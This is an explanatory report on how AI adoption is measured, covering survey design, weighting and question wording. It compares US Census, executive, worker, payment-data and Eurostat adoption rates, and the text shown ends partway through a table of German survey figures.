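# Measuring How Far AI Has Spread Through Economies, and Comparing Countries

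## What AI diffusion is and why no one has a central count

AI diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence through an economy. It covers how many people and firms use AI, how much they use it, and for what. Several organisations publish headline figures that look hard to reconcile. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey report from the consulting firm McKinsey, found that nearly nine in ten respondents work at organisations that regularly use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American firms using AI at 19.8%. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) in the second quarter of 2026, as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 in *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง*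 (2026).

All three figures can be true because they measure different things. McKinsey asked people about their employers, the Census Bureau asked firms about the previous two weeks, and Microsoft estimated how many individuals use AI. The last two figures nearly match by coincidence.

### Why economists care how far AI has spread

Economists call a technology a general purpose technology if many industries can use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and it prompts its users to build new inventions around it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) describes AI as potentially one too.

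Inventing such a technology does little for an economy by itself. The gain is roughly the share of all work that the technology touches, multiplied by the saving on that work. If a task makes up one percent of all work, a tool that halves the time it takes saves half a percent of working time. Most of the room for a larger gain is in the share of work the technology touches, which grows through diffusion. Diffusion also involves changing how work is done, not just buying the technology. American factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The larger gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their plants around many small motors.

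In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and expects its ultimate impact to depend on how far it spreads across the important industries. A McKinsey survey also shows some sign of the factory pattern. Among the 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant, nearly three-quarters said the organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the managers were describing their own successes.

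The argument has a gap, because if AI speeds up research itself, heavy use in a few laboratories could change growth well before the typical firm has changed anything. Allen raises the related possibility that the volume of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model's work is counted) used in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI infrastructure. A count of users would not capture either effect.

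### How to read an adoption rate

An adoption rate is the share of a stated group that used AI in a stated period. Calculating one requires four choices, and each can change the result substantially.

The unit is the thing counted, usually a person or a firm. If 30 of a firm's 5,000 employees use AI, the firm is one adopter in a count of firms, but adds 30 users and 4,970 non-users to a count of workers.

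The denominator is the group that a rate is a share of. Allen cites two surveys with different denominators. In one, from late 2025, 33% of workers who already used generative AI used it daily. In the other, 12% of all workers did.

Weighting determines how much each unit counts. It matters a great deal for firms because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. In the United States, by Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, puts adoption at 18% when every firm counts equally and at 32% when firms are weighted by their number of workers. The 32% counts every employee of an adopting firm, including drivers and cashiers who may not use AI, so it is not the share of workers who use it.

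The reference period is the time a survey question covers. Someone who tried a chatbot once, in January, would count as a user in a May survey about whether people have ever used one, but not in a May survey about use in the last two weeks.

With these in hand the three opening figures come apart fairly easily.

| Figure | Unit | Denominator | Weighting | Reference period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, nearly 90% | Organisation, as one respondent describes it | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | By each country's share of world GDP | None stated; "regular" use |
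| U.S. Census Bureau, 19.8% | Firm | US employers | Every firm equally | Previous two weeks |
| Microsoft, in RYT9, 18.8% | Person | World population aged 15 to 64 | Every person equally | One quarter |

The McKinsey figure needs the most care. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, a comparison of adoption measures, notes that 36% of the respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and that the result is not a count of all firms. The respondents are also mostly senior. Of the 1,490 who answered a question about their own experience with AI, 72% were top executives (654) or other executives and senior managers (424). Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. If so, this raises the McKinsey figure.

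The survey also doesn't give a clean trend, because McKinsey has changed its definition of "use" since the survey began in 2017. That year it meant AI in a core part of the business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it meant at least one AI capability embedded in processes or products. From 2020 it meant adoption in at least one function, and since 2025 it has meant regular use in at least one function. Each change is a series break, meaning that figures from before and after it cannot simply be joined. Comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are more reliable because the definition stayed the same, and when McKinsey looked separately at the 552 people who answered in both years, their answers matched those of the full sample.

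### Access, use, intensity, depth and effect

Even a perfectly specified rate covers only one aspect of diffusion. It helps to distinguish five: whether people have access to AI, whether they use it at all, how intensively they use it, how deeply it reaches into a business's functions and tasks, and what economic effect it has.

Access to AI can be much more widespread than its use. Microsoft has long been building its assistant, Copilot, into its operating system and office programs. Vivek (2026) reports in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* that under 4.5% of the businesses that subscribe to Microsoft 365 pay for Copilot, and that a much smaller share use it every week.

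The gap between any use and intensity of use is just as large. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports on a series of nationally representative American surveys, covers several of the five levels. In August 2026, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of employed respondents used it for work. But work with generative AI took up only 5.3% of all working hours, and the time it saved equalled 2.1% of all working hours. These last two figures imply that workers save around 24 minutes for each hour they spend with the tools. That saving is self-reported, and an employer gains from it only if the worker uses the saved time productively. A writer could accurately cite this one source to show either that AI is everywhere or that it has barely begun to spread.

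Depth of adoption looks modest in the official American data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopting firms use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. Since only 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 8% of all American firms were using it in four or more functions. In McKinsey's sample of larger organisations, 56% of respondents reported using it in three or more. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) also distinguishes AI use, where a firm applies AI in at least one function, from AI integration, where AI has become part of recurring processes. By these definitions, a firm can use AI in many functions without having integrated it into any of them.

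Economic effect is the hardest of the five to establish. Eight in ten McKinsey respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. That share was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of AI-using organisations scaling it across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. As Benaich points out, the 37% is a reported outcome. It does not estimate what profits would have been without AI, which would require a comparison with similar firms or workers that did not use it.

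### Four hard cases

An employee who drafts a work report with a free chatbot on a private account will say in a survey of workers that she uses AI. Her manager, answering a survey of firms, may say in good faith that the firm does not. Allen notes that early workplace surveys found a good deal of use without management's knowledge or approval, and that 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI. Allen also doubts that hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives now report such high rates of use. That seems right for whether a firm uses AI at all, but it leaves open how much of the use inside the firm its managers can see.

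AI built into office software raises the opposite problem. When a company renews its usual licence, all its staff may gain access to an AI assistant at once. They may never use it, or they may accept its suggestions without thinking of them as AI. Microsoft's global estimate covers selected AI websites and apps and excludes AI inside productivity tools and enterprise systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes the estimate.

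Someone who types a question into a search engine and reads the AI-written summary above the links may or may not count as an AI user, depending on the definition. This person needs no AI account, pays nothing, and may not have wanted AI at all. They are not a user if use means choosing an AI tool, but they are if it means benefiting from a model's output. Under the second definition, a search company could create millions of users by changing the layout of a page. Both definitions are defensible, and respondents to the same questionnaire will apply different ones unless it tells them which to use.

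Finally, a programmer might set an AI agent to work in the evening and read the result the next morning. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. In a count of users, the programmer is one person, the same as a colleague who asked a chatbot for a synonym. In a count of hours spent with AI, the night's work may come to ten minutes. The share of working hours is therefore a sensible measure of intensity for chatbots but does not work for agents, for which token counts are better. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that the cost per token has fallen while the number of tokens has risen even faster, and one in five respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Token counts are also flawed, because a wordier model uses more tokens to do the same job.

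### Why there is no meter

AI use has no records comparable to those for electricity and cars. Electricity is metered in a standard unit and cars must be registered, so officials can calculate national totals by adding up existing records. Even these totals have limits, since a meter reading does not show whether the electricity ran a lathe or a lamp.

No one has a central count of AI use partly because of the way people buy it. A firm may use AI for free, or pay for it through a subscription for each employee, a cloud bill that also covers storage and web hosting, or the price of software it would have bought anyway. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Benaich cautions that this index can miss free tools and purchases made outside Ramp, and that a payment does not show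 that anyone used what the firm bought.

National statistics do not separate out AI, because the usual classifications of products and industries have no category for it. A chatbot subscription is counted under spending on software and information services. Use also crosses borders. A designer in Nairobi might pay for an American company's model that runs on servers in Ireland, in which case the use takes place in Kenya but the sale and the computing are recorded elsewhere.

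The companies that run the models have detailed records, and they decide what to publish. For example, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses ChatGPT data to trace which groups of workers and which tasks account for the activity inside adopting firms. However, each provider's records cover only its own customers.

Researchers who want to compare countries therefore use substitutes. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the paper behind Microsoft's estimate, say that consistent, population-wide data on AI use by country is lacking. They built their own measure from telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send back to Microsoft, but those records are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They also point out that the World Bank relied on web-traffic data from the firm Semrush, which leaves out the roughly one-third of humanity without reliable internet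 access. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* also uses web-traffic data, from another commercial firm, Similarweb.

Benaich and *The Agentic Economy* both advise against averaging these scattered figures into a single index. They are right, because a share of firms and a share of people have no common denominator.

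## The United States: one country, many adoption rates

In the winter of 2025–26, researchers measured AI use in the American economy and got rates of 18%, 32%, 41%, 47% and 78%. The figures differ in who answered, what counted as use and how the researchers weighted the answers. Because they all describe the same country over about three months, they are useful for finding out how much an adoption rate depends on the method.

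### The Census Bureau's survey of employers

The 18% figure and its employment-weighted equivalent, 32%, come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau releases every two weeks. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm employers into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel at a time, so each firm is asked every 12 weeks. By Allen's count, about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025, roughly one in ten of those asked. The survey excludes self-employed people who have no employees.

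Successive releases cover different firms, so a small dip between two of them means little. The rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February 2026 and was back at 18.9% a month later, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied. Averaging six consecutive releases, which counts each panel once, removes much of this noise.

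The answer also depends on who fills in the form. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, a study of AI adoption in Europe and the United States, that the bureau does not specify who should respond. The other questions, such as those on revenue and operating capacity, require a broad view of the business, but someone with that view may not know what software the marketing team used last week. Excluding the roughly one-tenth of firms that answered "do not know" in late 2025 would raise the adoption rate from 18% to about 20%, and counting them all as users would raise it to just under 30%.

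In September 2023 the bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% that month to about 10% in late 2025.

### The new question of November 2025

The old wording was deliberately strict because, Allen explains, the Census Bureau wanted to count significant use of AI and leave out incidental use. But the wording also confused people. The bureau tested new AI questions in cognitive interviews, in which a tester asks respondents how they understood the questions. The bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* gives generative AI and uses of AI outside production as reasons for the new questions.

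Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the interviewers' findings. Some respondents did not see their business as producing goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no, but later in the interview described using AI to hire staff, keep accounts or manage projects, or as a feature of software they already had.

The old rate was low partly because the question covered only AI used in production, and partly because some firms answered it incorrectly. For example, a bakery that used AI only to hire staff was right to answer no, but a law firm that drafted contracts with AI should have answered yes, since contracts are the service it sells. No one can separate the two effects using the published figures.

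From 17 November 2025 the bureau asked instead about AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. The increase varied so much by industry that no single multiplier could convert the old series into the new one. In Allen's figures, the rate for professional services rose 47%, from about 23% to 33%, while the manufacturing rate rose 159%, from about 5% to 12%.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for nearly a year that the official rate was too low. He welcomed the new wording because so much American work happens in finance, sales and customer service departments. But the change was controversial inside the Census Bureau. One of its economists, whom Kharazian does not name, told him that it meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025.

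Kharazian overstates part of his case when he writes that the official rate refused to budge. It had nearly tripled in two years. The loss that worried the bureau's economist is also real. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* reported that the official rate slipped from 9.3% to 8.4% in the summer of 2025, and a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies cutting back. The bureau dropped the old question that autumn, so it is now very hard to check whether large companies really paused. The bureau could have avoided this problem by putting each wording to half the sample for a few months. Still, it was right to change the question, because many respondents misunderstood it and more of the same answers would have been of little use.

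The new question probably still undercounts users. Bick and colleagues argue that one general question with a few examples identifies fewer users than a list of specific technologies. The bureau found a higher rate when it listed 18 technologies in a supplement in the winter of 2023–24 than when it asked its standard question. Bick and colleagues project an American rate of 34% for early 2025, based on European answers to such a list.

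### Business functions and workers' tasks

The bureau ran a second supplement on AI between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, and published the results with its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) in May. The supplement covered 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 52% of adopting firms used AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. About 9% of all firms therefore used AI in sales and marketing, the most common function. Very large firms in information, finance and professional services had much higher rates, at 50% to 60%.

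The bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. This rate was higher, at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. The most common uses of generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Among firms using AI, 65% used it for three tasks or fewer, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks.

In the survey, 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, and 23% reported that workers used it in their tasks. So in at least one firm in twenty, the respondent knew that workers used AI in their tasks but did not count it as use by the business. Other firms reported AI in a business function but not in any worker's tasks, so the share of firms with either kind of use must be above 23%.

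### The series up to autumn 2026

Under the new wording, adoption rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's table. The table dates each figure by the end of the two weeks the question covers. The bureau's own articles use the end of the collection period, two weeks later, so the bureau's 19.8% for 3 May appears in the table under 19 April.

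Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have become fairly accurate. A working paper by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared expected AI use in the BTOS with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

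AI adoption is highest among large firms but does not rise steadily with firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six releases up to early October 2026 and found an adoption rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30% in February. The rate was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, slightly higher than among those with five to nineteen. The small firms' rise is recent. As late as May, the U.S. Census Bureau had found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

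Industry matters at least as much as size. In the bureau's May figures, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Health care and social assistance reached 27.6% in early October, and hotels and restaurants were at 8% in late 2025.

The question changed again after Executive Order 14434 renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Since 19 October 2026, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be AI. Willison shows that the examples changed at the same time. The old list included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one includes generative tools for marketing and coding, virtual agents for customer service, and software that forecasts or sets prices.

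The two changes could have opposite effects on reported use, since an unfamiliar name may put people off while familiar examples remind them of tools they use. The net effect looks small so far, with the first two readings under the new wording at 24.2% and 25.0%. The share of firms answering "do not know" has risen to 13.9%, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that no one has established that the renaming caused the rise. The new wording is still a second break in the series, eleven months after the first.

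### What workers report

The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, asks workers directly about their use of AI. It is modelled on the government's main household survey of the labour market, and 5,000 to 6,000 people typically answer its AI questions. Respondents see a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Allen reports that 40.7% said yes in November 2025, up 9.7 percentage points in a year. In the same survey, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week.

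Bick and colleagues, some of whom run the survey, offer reasonable evidence that its online sample is not unusually fond of technology. Its results match government surveys on employment, hours and earnings, and its rate of ChatGPT use matches that of a survey that recruited people by random postal address and included some without internet access. The survey misses AI that is not generative, such as the machine learning in a warehouse system. It also misses generative AI that workers do not notice, such as summaries in search results, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound.

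The worker survey and the BTOS show the same industries in the lead, but their adoption rates differ, sometimes widely. In wholesale trade, Allen puts adoption at 48% of workers and 13% of firms.

Weighting cannot explain this gap. If 41% of workers use AI, the share of workers at firms where somebody uses it should be well above 41%, because few firms have every employee using AI. But the BTOS measure of that share, the employment-weighted share of firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, is also 41%. Both surveys could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and almost no one elsewhere did. The worker survey also covers people the BTOS leaves out, such as the self-employed, who may account for part of the discrepancy. The rest suggests that many people who answer for their firms do not know how much their colleagues use AI, or that workers overreport their use. Allen's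 doubts about hidden use rest on executives' answers, so they have little bearing on the BTOS, whose respondents may not be senior executives.

The two surveys have also moved differently since November. Bick and colleagues found a rate of 43% among American workers in a separate sample in January and February 2026, but the Real-Time Population Survey's rate, published by Harvard University's tracker, was 40.5% in August, almost the same as in November. The BTOS rate rose by six points over roughly the same nine months. Firms may have formally adopted tools that their employees already used, or respondents may have become more willing to count such use.

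### What executives report

The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In November 2025 the bank asked 1,032 executives which of seven kinds of AI their firms used. The list included text generation with large language models, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other", and a firm counted as an adopter if it used at least one. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms were adopters and 54% used language models. Unweighted, the figures were 69% and 46%.

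Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, combined this survey with parallel ones in Britain, Germany and Australia, covering nearly 6,000 firms in all. Their average across the four countries is also 69%, so it is easy to confuse with the unweighted American figure. They argue that senior executives are the best people to ask because executives can see the whole firm, and they suspect that the Census Bureau's respondents are less well informed.

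Bick and colleagues raise two criticisms. One is that the sample contains too many large firms. They cite documentation in which roughly 30% of the firms have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2% of all American firms. Allen counted only the firms that answered the AI questions and found that 47% were that large. The table combines his figures with the BTOS rates that Willison calculated.

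| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of BTOS responses | Share of executive survey responses | BTOS adoption rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The unweighted 69% is therefore the share of firms using AI in a sample where more than a quarter of firms have at least 250 employees, not the share of all American firms. But firm size leaves most of the gap unexplained. If the BTOS had the executive survey's mix of firm sizes, the rates in the last column would give an overall rate of about 31%, even though they are nearly a year more recent than the 69%.

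The other criticism is that the executives answered a question about their own use of AI before the one about their firm's. A finance director who has just said that she uses a chatbot may be reluctant to say that her firm does not use AI, even if she is the only person there who does. Yotzov and colleagues found that over two-thirds of executives use AI in a typical week, for an average of only 1.5 hours, and that a similar share report that their firms use it. This similarity is only weak evidence that some executives treated the two questions as one, because executives who use AI may well run the firms that use it. Removing the personal question for half the sample would show whether it affects the answers about firms, and Bick and colleagues recommend research of this sort.

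Allen treats the employment-weighted figure as a good upper bound on workers' access to AI tools. That use seems right, since nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on productivity so far.

### What businesses pay for

Ramp's AI Index measures AI adoption with payment data instead of a survey. The data cover the card, invoice and bank-transfer payments that Ramp processes for more than 85,000 American businesses. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product or service. The adoption rate rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that it reached 56.8% in October.

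Payment records are stronger evidence of AI adoption than managers' recollections, but a payment can reflect very little use. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, less than a dollar per working day. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The index counts each of these firms as one adopter, regardless of how much it spends.

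Besides free tools, payment data miss AI features inside other software, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog points out in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Kharazian warns that the index probably undercounts Google's Gemini, which many firms get with their office software. The same limits apply to JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which tracks payments for more than 500 AI tools by a much larger sample of 4.6 million firms.

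Ramp's rate is far above the official one, even though missing free use would lower it. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its 50.4% for March with the government's 18.9%. The report labels its figure as the share of U.S. businesses, and FRED Blog likewise writes of "more than half of all businesses". Both descriptions are wrong, because the figure is a share of Ramp's customers, who are not a random sample of businesses.

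Neither firm size nor industry alone can explain the difference between Ramp's figure and the BTOS rate. In early 2026, the BTOS rate was only about 30% even among firms with 250 or more employees, and that spring it was below 40% in the information sector. In the BTOS data, only the very largest firms in the most AI-heavy industries match Ramp's figure. Businesses that have moved their spending onto a platform like Ramp's are probably readier than others to buy other new software, regardless of size or industry.

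The two sources also rank industries differently. Manufacturing and retail are ahead of health care in Ramp's data, but in the BTOS, health care is above the national average and retail is well below it. Ramp's retailers and manufacturers may be unusual, or clinics may get their AI as part of medical software, where a payment index does not count it.

### How much of the spread the methods explain

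Allen judged that differences in samples and units of analysis were probably the main reason for the gap between the BTOS and the other surveys. A month after he published, the Census Bureau released the employment-weighted BTOS figure, which suggests that these differences explain less of the gap than he thought. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The whole gap can be split into steps using figures from the same winter, moving from functions to workers' tasks, then from the BTOS to executives' answers about language models, and finally to their answers about all kinds of AI.

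The split is rough. Taking the steps in another order would change their sizes, and the 24 points for other kinds of AI are especially uncertain because the BTOS question already covers all AI in principle. The first four rows of the table add up to the 60 points, and the remaining rows are separate comparisons.

| Design choice | Figures compared | Percentage points | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
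| Weighting firms by employment | 18% and 32%, BTOS | 14 | Little: the same answers, weighted differently |
| Workers' tasks instead of business functions | 32% and 41%, BTOS, weighted | 9 | Some firms report only one of the two, so the combined rate is higher |
| All listed kinds of AI instead of language models only | 54% and 78%, executive survey, weighted | 24 | The BTOS covers other AI too, but gives few examples |
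| **Left over between the BTOS and the executive survey** | 41% and 54%, weighted | 13 | Mixes respondents' knowledge, question order and who agrees to take part |
| Old BTOS wording and new | About 10% and 17.3% | 7 | Some real growth between the two readings |
| Use in the past week and any use | 35.2% and 40.7%, worker survey | 5.5 | Measured for workers, not firms |
| Leaving out "do not know" answers | 18% and about 20%, BTOS | 2 | Assumes unsure firms resemble the rest |
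| Firm size among Ramp's customers | 18% and about 30%, BTOS | At most 12 | Assumes every customer has 250 or more employees |
| **Left over between the BTOS and Ramp** | About 30% and 46.6% | At least 17 | Adding free use to Ramp's figure would widen it |

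## The United States and Europe: comparing official surveys

Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while official surveys of firms seemed to show the opposite. Early in 2025, 20% of firms in the European Union reported using AI, compared with 7% of American firms. But when researchers asked American and European workers the same questions a year later, 43% of the Americans and 32% of the Europeans said they used generative AI for their jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this contradiction to how the surveys asked about AI.

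### Eurostat's survey of firms

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of how firms use information and communication technology (ICT). National statistical offices in the 27 member states and five other European countries run it in the first quarter. In 2025 they surveyed 157,000 firms. The survey covers only firms with at least 10 employees and leaves out agriculture, mining, finance and public services.

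Eurostat tells the national offices that the ICT manager or a senior ICT professional should answer in larger firms, and the managing director or owner in smaller ones. It also says that someone who deals only with accounting should not fill in the form.

Respondents see a list of eight technologies and tick those their firm uses:

- analysing written language
- converting speech into a form that computers can read
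- generating text, speech or program code
- generating pictures, video or sound
- recognising objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automating workflows or helping with decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones

A firm counts as an AI user if it ticks at least one box. This includes a warehouse with a single self-driving vehicle and an estate agent who uses an image generator to make pictures for advertisements.

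The EU average was 8% in 2021, about the same in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The last increase may be partly artificial, because Eurostat added pictures, video and sound to its list only in 2025, and they immediately became the second most common category. A firm that used only an image generator in both years would have been counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025. Bick and colleagues point out that these tools also improved greatly between the two surveys, so there may have been few firms using them in 2024.

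Adoption in 2025 ranged from over 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden to under 10% in Greece, Poland, Romania and several other countries. Since 2021, the differences between countries have grown in percentage points but shrunk slightly relative to the average rate. The standard deviation of national rates (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average) doubled from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, and Bick and colleagues conclude from this that the early leaders are pulling further ahead. However, the average rate rose two and a half times over the same period.

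### The same question on both sides

The European survey and the American BTOS differ in almost every respect that affects an adoption rate, although the published rates from both count every firm equally.

| | Eurostat enterprise survey | BTOS |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | At least 10 employees; no agriculture, mining, finance or public services | Nonfarm employers of any size |
| What counts as use | Any of eight listed technologies, for any business purpose | Until November 2025, AI used in producing goods or services; since then, AI used in any business function |
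| Reference period | Current use | Previous two weeks |
| Respondent | ICT decision-maker, or the head of a smaller firm | Not specified |
| Timing | Once a year | Every two weeks |

Before November 2025, the surveys differed most in what they counted as use. Eurostat's questionnaire allows a closer comparison because firms that report using a technology also report which of seven business functions they use it for. One of these, "production or service processes", is close to the old American wording. On this narrower measure the order reverses, with 7% of American firms using AI in early 2025 and 4% of European ones. Only Sweden, at 9%, and Austria were ahead of the United States.

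The two questions match only loosely, however. Eurostat's examples of AI in production include predictive maintenance, surveillance drones and assembly robots, while the Census Bureau's examples were machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. A European consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot might not think of that as a production process, which would make the European figure too low. The two-week reference period probably makes the American figure too low as well. The United States probably leads on this measure, but a gap of three points between two such different surveys is not conclusive.

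### From 7% to 34%

We can also use the European data to guess how many American firms would have reported AI use for any purpose. Among European firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing or sales, 31% in organising business administration or management, 23% in accounting and finance, and 21% in production. So the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production. Countries with a high rate on one measure also tend to have a high rate on the other, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

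Bick and colleagues used this relationship to project a rate for American firms. Multiplying 7% by five gives 35%, and the line they fitted through the European countries gives 34%. Either rate would put American firms level with Dutch ones, near the top of the European range, and the contradiction between the worker and firm surveys would largely disappear.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau's new question on AI use in any business function gave a first result of 17.3%, half the projected rate. The projection was further off than this suggests, because it started from data for early 2025. By October, about 10% of American firms were using AI in production. Applied to that figure, the same method predicts 45.4%, as the St. Louis Fed acknowledges in a note.

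Broadening the American question therefore raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7, not five. The explanation Bick and colleagues prefer is that the new question still misses many uses that Eurostat's list would pick up. Another possibility is that American firms had interpreted the old question more broadly than European firms interpret "production". For example, an advertising agency that writes copy with AI is producing a service by the American wording, but in Europe it might tick marketing instead. The 7% would then be too high a starting point, and multiplying it by the European ratio would count some uses twice. The published data cannot show how often this happened. The change of question is the clearest evidence that the old wording missed a great deal of AI use, as the St. Louis Fed says, but also the best evidence that 34% was too high for the question the bureau now asks.

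### Which explanations survive

Firm size is the easiest explanation to test. Bick and colleagues recalculated the American figures for firms with at least 10 employees, to match the European survey. The production rate fell from 7.0% to 6.3%, because firms with one to four employees were then above-average users, and the projection fell from 34% to 30%. The first result from the new question rose from 17.3% to 19.4%. Bick and colleagues call both adjustments modest and conclude that the size limit does not materially affect the comparison.

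That conclusion is too strong. Each adjustment is small, but together they narrow the gap from about 17 percentage points to 11. The size limit therefore accounts for more than a third of the gap, though the remaining gap is still large.

The size limit can matter more in other countries. In Spain, 33.6% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 21.4% of smaller firms, according to the *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio electrónico en las empresas* from the national statistics institute (INE). The Dutch figures differ even more. Eurostat's 2025 rate for the Netherlands was about 34%. The Dutch statistical office's rate for that year, which covers firms with two or more employees, was 18%, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch business AI use more than doubles to 41% in 2026* (2026). Readers who compare the Dutch 34% with the American 17.3%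 could easily attribute to adoption a difference that comes from which firms the surveys cover.

Differences in industry coverage do not help explain the remaining gap. The BTOS includes finance, where about a third of American firms used AI in May 2026. Excluding finance, as Eurostat does, would lower the American rate and slightly widen the gap.

Better evidence supports the wording of the question as an explanation for the gap. In the Census Bureau's supplement of winter 2023–24, a question listing 18 technologies gave a rate of 8.8%, compared with 5.0% for the standard question. If a list raised the 19.4% rate by the same proportion, it would reach about 34%, more than enough to close the gap. But the supplement also asked about the previous six months instead of the previous two weeks. Some of the increase must come from firms that use AI only occasionally, and no one has separated the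 effect of the list from the effect of the longer period. The proportion may also have changed since then, because by late 2025 far more respondents knew what AI was without needing a list.

The choice of respondent is harder to judge. Yotzov and colleagues suspect that BTOS respondents know too little about their firms, which would make the American rate too low and explain why executives report so much more use. Germany provides a check, because their survey of executives and Eurostat's survey both cover German firms. Adoption was 65% in the executive survey and 26% in Eurostat's. A lack of knowledge cannot explain that difference, because Eurostat's respondents should be well informed too.

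A breakdown by technology shows where the two German surveys disagree most.

| Technology, German firms | Eurostat survey, early 2025 | Executive survey, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text (in Eurostat's list, also speech and code) | 9% | 46% |
| Generating pictures, video or sound | 14% | 30% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 6% | 21% |
| Recognising images | 7% | 15% |

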